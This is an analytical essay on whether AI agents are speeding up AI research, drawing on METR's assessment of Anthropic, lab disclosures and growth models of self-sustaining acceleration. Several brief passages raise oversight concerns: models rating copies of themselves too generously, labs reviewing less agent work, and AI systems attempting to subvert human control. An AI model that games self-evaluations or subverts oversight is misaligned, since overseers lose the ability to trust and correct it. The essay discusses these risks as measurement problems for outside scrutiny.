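The agents lose their advantage when review takes a little over four and a half minutes. The result is this sensitive because the team multiplies two small amounts, the saving and the review time, by 89,000.

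The team's time for review is also limited. Suppose each hour of agent work takes three minutes to review, and no researcher can spend more than a quarter of the year on review without neglecting other work. The ten researchers then have 5,000 hours for review, enough to check 100,000 hours of agent work. The work from the first $2 million of agents fits within this limit. If the lab spends a second $2 million on agents, the team can check only another 11,000 hours, which adds the equivalent of 0.3 researchers, and has no time to read the rest.

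An eleventh researcher is now worth more. She can spend 1,500 hours on her own research and 500 hours checking another 10,000 hours of agent work, which saves the team 1,000 hours. The team gains 2,500 hours in total, equivalent to 1.25 researchers, and the additional agent work costs $225,000 on top of her pay. Agents were at first a substitute for hiring her, but once review time is the limit, they become complements to researchers, because the lab needs more people to get any benefit from more agents.

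The example leaves out the chips for larger experiments. Anthropic's agents worked on a problem they could study cheaply. If every promising idea needs a $100,000 test, ten agents with twenty such ideas each will spend $20 million, and the lab will need better judgment about which ideas to drop more than it needs more ideas. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed similarly thought AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas and much more trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

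Anthropic has already met the first limit. As Claude's output grew, human code review became a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. If automated checks cut review from five minutes to three in the example, the net gain from agents would rise from 0.7 researchers to 2.2. But the reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the claude.ai bugs, so a lab would get this gain only if people keep looking for what the automated checks miss.

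### Why a lab may keep its best model for itself

Labs already use new models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A lab that finds such a model very useful for research could delay its release or never release it.

Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal. The study's summary gives a higher count, with 17 of all 25 interviewees expecting AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. The lower count is the better guide to what people thought a lab would do with a particular model, because the higher one describes a broader trend and includes governments. Both counts are imprecise because Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviews into categories.

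Interviewees mentioned the fear of helping competitors most often, and those in ten transcripts mentioned scarce compute. One former frontier lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Using the same compute to serve customers would bring in about $680,000, at Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026. If he is right, the lab should use the compute for its own research. But his figure is a guess, and the lab saves $1 million only if it would otherwise have paid those salaries. Spending another $100,000 on research agents may also produce work that nobody has time to review.

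In six transcripts, interviewees worried that releasing a model would spread the lab's abilities to others, who could distill or misuse it. There is some evidence that this already happens. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and says these customers likely include other labs training on Claude's answers. That share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Blocking such a customer might stop a copier, but Anthropic would also lose the revenue.

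Interviewees also gave various reasons for releasing a model besides the need for money. In seven transcripts, they expected governments to step in. One thought the FBI would raid a lab that tried to keep such a system to itself, while others imagined reporting rules and compulsory access for government agencies. In four transcripts, interviewees argued that outsiders could get more value from a model than the lab could. A lab knows a lot about AI but very little about designing bridges, for example, so it may earn more by selling its model to engineers than by trying to do their work.

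Six transcripts included the argument that whether a lab would hold back its best model depends on the company. A lab inside a large technology firm can go without revenue from that model for longer than a lab that depends on selling access. By this reasoning, Google is better placed than Anthropic to hold a model back. But Anthropic told investors that the compute it devotes to internal use keeps "continuously accelerating our pace of development", so it has a reason to put its own researchers first when chips are short, even if it also sells the model.

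### How labs measure their own automation

The oldest of the labs' own measures is the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By the following spring the figure was above 30%. Google's figure covers all its products, including search and advertising, so it describes a much broader group of programmers than an AI lab's research staff.

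In May 2026, more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code could be traced to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and because the remaining lines include files that other software generates automatically.

Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports newer figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Rai writes that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Mint gives the same two figures.

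In June, Anthropic had put the increase at eight times for the second quarter, and engineers probably didn't become more than five times as productive in three months. Part of the difference may arise because the earlier figure describes the "typical" engineer and the later one describes the average, which a few people running huge numbers of agents can raise a great deal. If nine out of ten engineers produce 8 times as much code as before and the tenth produces 378 times as much, the average is 45 times. Anthropic thought even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

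The 90% and 45-fold figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the new code, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's average daily output in 2024. Yet engineers now spend less time writing code line by line, and one Anthropic employee hadn't written any for about five months. So Claude's true share must be well above 90%, or much of the rest is generated automatically, or the company measures contributions by something other than lines. In any of these cases, outsiders can learn little from the share of code about how much work people still do.

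According to Rai, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. This comparison leaves out stock, which may be the larger part of a researcher's pay. Providing that internal use may also have cost Anthropic only about a seventh of its value at customer prices, since in the first half of 2026 the company spent only about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar they paid. But customers were waiting for compute, so Anthropic could have sold much of that capacity, and the value at customer prices is closer to what it gave up.

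Rai doesn't report the comparison for later months, but payroll is unlikely to have exceeded the value of internal use again, because that value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month. If the April payroll was $100 million and the growth was steady, internal use in September would have been worth about $3.2 billion at customer prices and cost perhaps $470 million to provide. Anthropic's total compute bill averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, so internal use would have taken up about a seventh of it, somewhat more than the 5–10% that AI 2027 projected for running AI researchers. If most of the growth came before April, the share would be smaller.

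Spending on agents shows how much a lab uses them, but not how much responsibility it gives them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code while leading about a quarter of the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a model rated other copies of itself too generously, the reported share would be too high, and a change in the rating models could also affect the trend.

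In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had one. It defines the intern as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the deadline, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself. Even on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed a person to step in, so the system still takes up some of its supervisors' time.

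OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the intern, which works on problems that people have chosen and defined, the researcher would also have to choose the problems. Anthropic's models still did worst at this when compared with skilled people.

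## How much faster research has become

Estimates of the speed-up from AI tend to be smaller for a researcher's whole output than for a single task, and smaller still for how quickly a lab's models improve. The share of research work that agents do doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, half of them spent coding. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours, so she gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding couldn't raise this above 2, because the other 50 hours would remain. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the project would take about 43 hours and she would get 2.3 times as much done, which is more than faster coding alone could achieve.

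This arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, assumes that each project needs as much code as before. But a researcher who can get code with almost no effort may use more of it. For example, she might run five extra analyses instead of spending a day deciding which one to run.

Anthropic's contributors each day merge eight times as much code as they used to, which suggests that something like this is happening. Kwa points out that if every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, and coding used to take half the time, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the agents were. So either the new code is worth much less per line than the old, or researchers have changed the mix.

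Kwa assumes that the code is equally good and works backwards from the eightfold increase. In his simplest model, research output is

(code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. He sets β at one half and assumes that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Extra code might be a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 when code and other work must be combined in fixed proportions and 1 in this model. Kwa calculates, for different values of σ, what would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold.

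| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (σ = 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would have produced this much code only if agents had made coding extremely fast, which would also have freed most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would have moved nearly all their time into coding, so a modest speed-up would be enough to explain the extra code.

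This result is stable partly by luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. They don't cancel for the 45-fold increase that Anthropic gave for the third quarter. With that figure, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2, so the newer figure is a much poorer guide to uplift than the 8-fold one.

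The inference from the eightfold figure could also fail in several ways that Kwa discusses. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, this lowers the uplift from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1.

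But Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, but AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before. At METR, people have used agents to build a tool that maps a project's dependencies, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. Some people enjoy working with agents and spend too much time on it. Allowing for all this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

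He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Public data can't settle the argument, because the answer depends on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time and what the extra code is for.

A lab's pace rises by less than its researchers' output, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which a lab's speed-up is

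(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.5 makes the lab about 1.7 times as fast. The lab would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace through researchers alone.

### Trials and surveys of individual workers

With a randomized trial, researchers don't have to guess what people would have done without AI. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 open-source developers a list of tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

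This result is now out of date as a measure of productivity. The developers used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little experience with them. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers believed the tools had and the measured effect is still relevant, because most later evidence relies on self-reports.

METR then ran another trial, covering late 2025. By then, according to Kwa, developers valued AI so much that METR could no longer measure its effect with a randomized trial. If a developer refuses to do a task without AI, METR has nothing to compare the AI-assisted version with. The trial also understates the gain if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most. METR expects such trials to become more expensive too, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing.

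METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking about the value of their work as well as their speed, and published the results in May. Respondents typically reported a larger gain in speed than in value, perhaps because some of the work AI sped up was not very valuable. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

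Some evidence suggests that even the answers about value are too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

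Counting finished products is a way to check the speedup without relying on anyone's memory. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Kwa's simplest formula, 2.8 times as much code would produce about 1.7 times as much output. To match the observed 1.3 times, β would have to be about a quarter rather than a half, and Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would then imply an uplift of only 1.7.

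The comparison is rough because 180% is the top of a range and releasing software differs from doing research. A release may have to wait for testing, design and approval, while an internal experiment only has to answer a question. Still, the result suggests that much of the extra code goes into work that never becomes a finished product, or into parts of a project that weren't delaying it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

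None of these methods measures how fast a lab's models improve. The most complete attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

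Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. The data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

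METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, which finished training between July and October.

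Other choices affect the estimate more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor estimate for Anthropic.

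After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a way to check the answer. A model can get much better at these without improving as much at work with vague goals.

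The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier growth rate. Suppose a lab's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If temporary problems had held the earlier rate down from a normal 12, the acceleration over the normal rate would be only about 1.6 times. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the AECI had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

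### Ruling out training compute

Labs usually train each generation of models with more compute than the last, and this alone improves them. But growth in training compute can explain an acceleration only if that growth sped up, because steady growth was already contributing to progress beforehand. Suppose growing compute supplied 4 of the 10 points a year in the example above. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 4 of the later 19, and the contribution from everything else would have risen from 6 points a year to 15, a factor of 2.5.

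METR, which had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of training, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Outsiders don't have those figures, so they can't repeat the check.

This finding bears on an earlier dispute about what caused a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models. In early 2026, Todd doubted that the cause was AI-assisted research. One explanation he found more plausible was that Anthropic had trained a much larger model than usual, which would bring future gains forward without a lasting change in the pace of progress. The higher price of Mythos suggested that it might be about five times as large as the previous model.

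Such a one-off jump should be followed by slower progress, but METR found that adding the later internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. A single oversized model is therefore a less convincing explanation for the whole year, though it may still explain part of the jump Todd was looking at.

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have several causes. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, and its research compute, which includes experiments as well as training, also grew several-fold. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure depends on METR's judgment of how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same staff and chips but without agents, which no experiment can show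 directly.

### Why a twelvefold gain in self-reports isn't a twelvefold speed-up

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that staff using Mythos 5 had given a figure half as high a few months earlier.

Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. By Greenblatt's formula, if every researcher were 12 times as productive, Anthropic would be improving its models about 3.9 times as fast, even without more compute. That is nearly twice METR's best guess and more than the threefold speedup that METR would have found unsurprising. Either people greatly overrate what AI does for them, or compute and coordination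 hold a lab back more than the formula assumes.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey results were little help in judging the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also miscounted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

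The interviews may be more informative than the polls about how the work has changed. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that work done entirely by AI plays a smaller part, though there are signs that this part will soon grow.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to state which conclusions depended on the missing material.

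Readers can compare the published AECI estimates with other benchmarks and with the performance of public models. They can do much less to check the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because it rests largely on data about Anthropic's methods and staff. METR says that the report doesn't make the evidence transparent to the public, and that people have to rely on its judgment more than they ideally should.

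Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" and that the details are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible and both favor redaction, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead. McCandlish also said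 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. It wrote that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2 already.

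METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about 2" would have described the evidence better. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

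### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for increasingly capable models. Anthropic meets the threshold if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its progress. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the company as "well short" of this. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling, although Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. In November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

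METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration seems to contradict the September finding, but the two measure different things.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2 | AI's effect on Anthropic's research |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | AI's effect on Anthropic's research |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Benchmark scores, without the newest internal models |
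| METR, November | 1.9 | Benchmark scores, with the newest internal models |
| METR, November | About 2 | Overall judgment, with all causes included |

Anthropic's test counts only the acceleration that AI caused. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it. METR's best guess is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that the company was still below the threshold.

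However, METR's range is too wide to settle the question. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.24 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3. Anthropic also requires the doubling to be *sustained*, and it is unclear whether a few months of fast progress would count.

People at METR have leaned towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed its threshold or is very close. Mowshowitz quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report, as writing that Anthropic appears to have already passed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The two judgments are compatible because an early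 warning is supposed to come before the danger.

### Why other trends look steadier

Outside Anthropic, the evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear change of pace in the last year. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one can argue that there was a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change, but he says the internal models rule this out.

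Part of the difference comes from the delay between training and release. A model that finishes training in September may reach the public months later, or never, so an index of public models can fail to show a recent acceleration even if it is real. If the acceleration lasts, it should show up in public scores as Anthropic releases these models or their successors.

The two measures also differ in that Epoch AI tracks the best model from any lab, while METR tracked only Anthropic's models. Suppose Anthropic was 10 points behind the leader and caught up in a year when the leader gained 14 points. Anthropic's models would have gained 24 points while the frontier advanced at its usual pace. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when other labs' models are included. This is consistent with Anthropic catching up, but also with other labs tuning more heavily to benchmarks. Either way, METR's estimate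 for Anthropic can't stand in for the whole industry.

OpenAI's results on real research tasks are another reason for caution. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads them as flat over a period when the company's scores on many other tests rose. His evidence comes from a different lab and an earlier date than METR's, and it concerns how well models do research tasks, not how fast a lab improves its models.

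Both findings could be true. A model that does no better at a whole research task can still save its users time by writing code or finding errors, and Anthropic's staff described this kind of help to METR. But if Naam is right, rapid gains on well-specified tasks don't necessarily lead to gains in research ability. That would strengthen METR's warning that an index built from easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress.

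### What labs could report

Many of these disagreements persist because labs choose which figures to publish and tend to pick striking ones, such as lines of code. Chan and colleagues propose measures that labs should track and report instead. Besides the staffing and spending figures mentioned earlier, these include how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert human control.

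Data on how researchers spend their time would help with Kwa's problem. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time on coding, extra code is a moderate substitute for other work, and Kwa can estimate uplift even from the 45-fold figure. If coding has fallen to a sixth of their time, code is a poor substitute and they have moved on to other bottlenecks. A lab could survey a sample of staff each quarter without revealing anything about its methods.

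Data on compute spending would help separate the possible causes of an acceleration. If a lab doubles its pace while its experimental compute grows fivefold, the added compute could explain the speedup, which it couldn't if the lab were still using the same chips. The data would have to separate compute for experiments from compute for running agents, a breakdown labs don't currently publish.

Chan and colleagues also ask whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster. Neither can be determined from a single speed-up figure. A lab could double its pace partly by reviewing less of its agents' work, and its benchmark scores would look the same as if it had found a better way to do research. Records of how much agent work people review, and of the errors and attempts at subversion they find, would help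 outsiders distinguish these cases.

Surveys are still useful where nothing else is practical. METR recommends that labs ask about the value of people's work rather than their speed, and that they survey managers or staff who study productivity in preference to individual contributors. It would also like to run its own survey inside several companies so that reported gains can be compared across labs.

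## Whether faster research feeds on itself, and what that means for timelines

If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. That pace could hold steady or fade, or it could keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. Cunningham and colleagues call the last possibility *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that capabilities improve faster and faster even if the lab adds no staff, chips or other outside inputs.

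An *intelligence explosion*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time, is a much stronger claim than this, though people often confuse the two. Full automation of research guarantees neither outcome, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an explosion. A lab could hand all its research to such machines and still slow down if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

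### When ideas get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it can take this form:

yearly gain in efficiency = (research labor)^λ × (algorithmic efficiency)^(1 − β).

The first exponent, λ, determines how much a lab gains from adding researchers. The second, 1 − β, is the elasticity of new gains with respect to the efficiency the lab has already reached. It is high if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and low if those discoveries have used up the easy ideas.

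Suppose λ is 1 and the second exponent is 0.5. A lab starts with an efficiency of 1 and gains 1 a year, or 100%. By the time its efficiency reaches 4, the same staff gain 2 a year, or only 50%. The lab would need twice the staff to get back to 100%. If the second exponent were 1.5, the same staff would gain 8 a year at an efficiency of 4, or 200%, and progress would keep speeding up.

With a fixed staff, research speeds itself up only if the second exponent is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that put it well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI also find that past progress alone isn't enough. Labs have kept up their pace by hiring people and buying chips.

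### Adding AI that does research

The next step is to let the models help. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same training compute, the model does more of the research, and the research produces better methods. This loop adds to the direct effect of past discoveries, so the condition becomes

direct effect + (response of new gains to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

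If the direct effect is 0.5 and the loop adds 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress still slows down without more staff or chips. If the loop adds 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

Outsiders can't observe most of these responses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work with a lab's total research effort (people, AI tools and experimental compute together) and rearrange the condition as a product of three terms:

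return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the percentage growth in efficiency that each 1% of growth in effort can sustain. This measure already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If a lab has to triple its effort every year to triple its efficiency every year, the return is 1.

The product of the three terms is the loop's *gain*. Suppose it is 0.6 and a lab makes its training methods 10% more efficient. The resulting better model adds enough research effort for another 6%, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on. These improvements keep shrinking and add up to about 25%. With a gain of 1.1, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

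### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research using a study that found pre-training efficiency tripling each year. Because staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, the researchers assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, doubling training compute is associated with an increase of about 4.5 points. If doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, it also adds about 4.5 points. Because the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the gain to reach 1, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

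Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet the condition.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. If research effort did rise fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point.

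The difference grows quickly. If models gain 15 points in a year, an increase of 15% per point multiplies research effort by 8.1, while 9% per point multiplies it by 3.6.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overstated their gains, and labor is only part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula for a lab's pace, quadrupling labor with the same chips multiplies research effort by only about 2.1, or 5% per point.

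But an average also wouldn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff 1.2 times as productive and the last 8 made them another 3.3 times as productive. The total gain is still about fourfold, but the second half averages about 16% per point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

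### How weak the inputs are

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for training as a whole, including post-training, that are higher than the figure for pre-training alone. Keeping their other numbers unchanged gives the following thresholds.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Effort each point must add | Points a year from efficiency alone |
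|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 15 |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But the last column gives a reason to doubt growth that fast. Tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year, slightly more than the 14 that Epoch AI measured for the top score. That leaves nothing for training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year and should have added 9 or 10 points. With threefold growth, efficiency and compute together would add 16 or 17 points a year, which is closer to the measured gain.

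Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort at OpenAI may therefore have grown much faster than threefold a year, but how much faster depends on how small that share was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold rate, which dates from 2024, because their efficiency estimate is from the same year.

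Even rounding affects the result. The exact threshold is 0.154 in natural logarithms, or nearly 17% per point, which compounds to about tenfold over 15 points. These uncertainties are large enough that the calibration is more useful for identifying which measurements matter than for estimating how close labs are to the threshold.

### What a doubling of the pace implies

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published seven weeks after this paper, found that the pace had doubled. This does not prove that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a weaker loop can also double the pace. Labs keep adding staff and chips, and a loop with a gain below 1 multiplies the progress from those inputs. Adding up the successive rounds, as in the 10% example, gives an eventual pace of 1/(1 − gain) times the pace without the loop.

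| Gain | Effort added by each ECI point | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 9% | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 12% | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 14% | 10 times |
| 1 | 15% | No limit |

In the same model, if elasticities stay constant and staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a gain of 0.5 would be enough to explain a doubling. The 1.8 times attributed to AI under METR's 80% guess would require a gain of about 0.44.

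The table also shows that the threshold matters less than it first appears. A lab with a gain of 0.9, which is below the threshold, would still eventually improve its models ten times as fast for as long as it could keep adding staff and chips. Near the threshold, small errors in estimating the gain also greatly change the predicted pace.

This reading assumes that the pace has settled at about double. If the gain is above 1, the pace would also pass through double as it rose, so one measurement can't distinguish the two cases. METR reported no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It also said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

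### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate the uplift for individual researchers. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must have come from better methods, so methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before.

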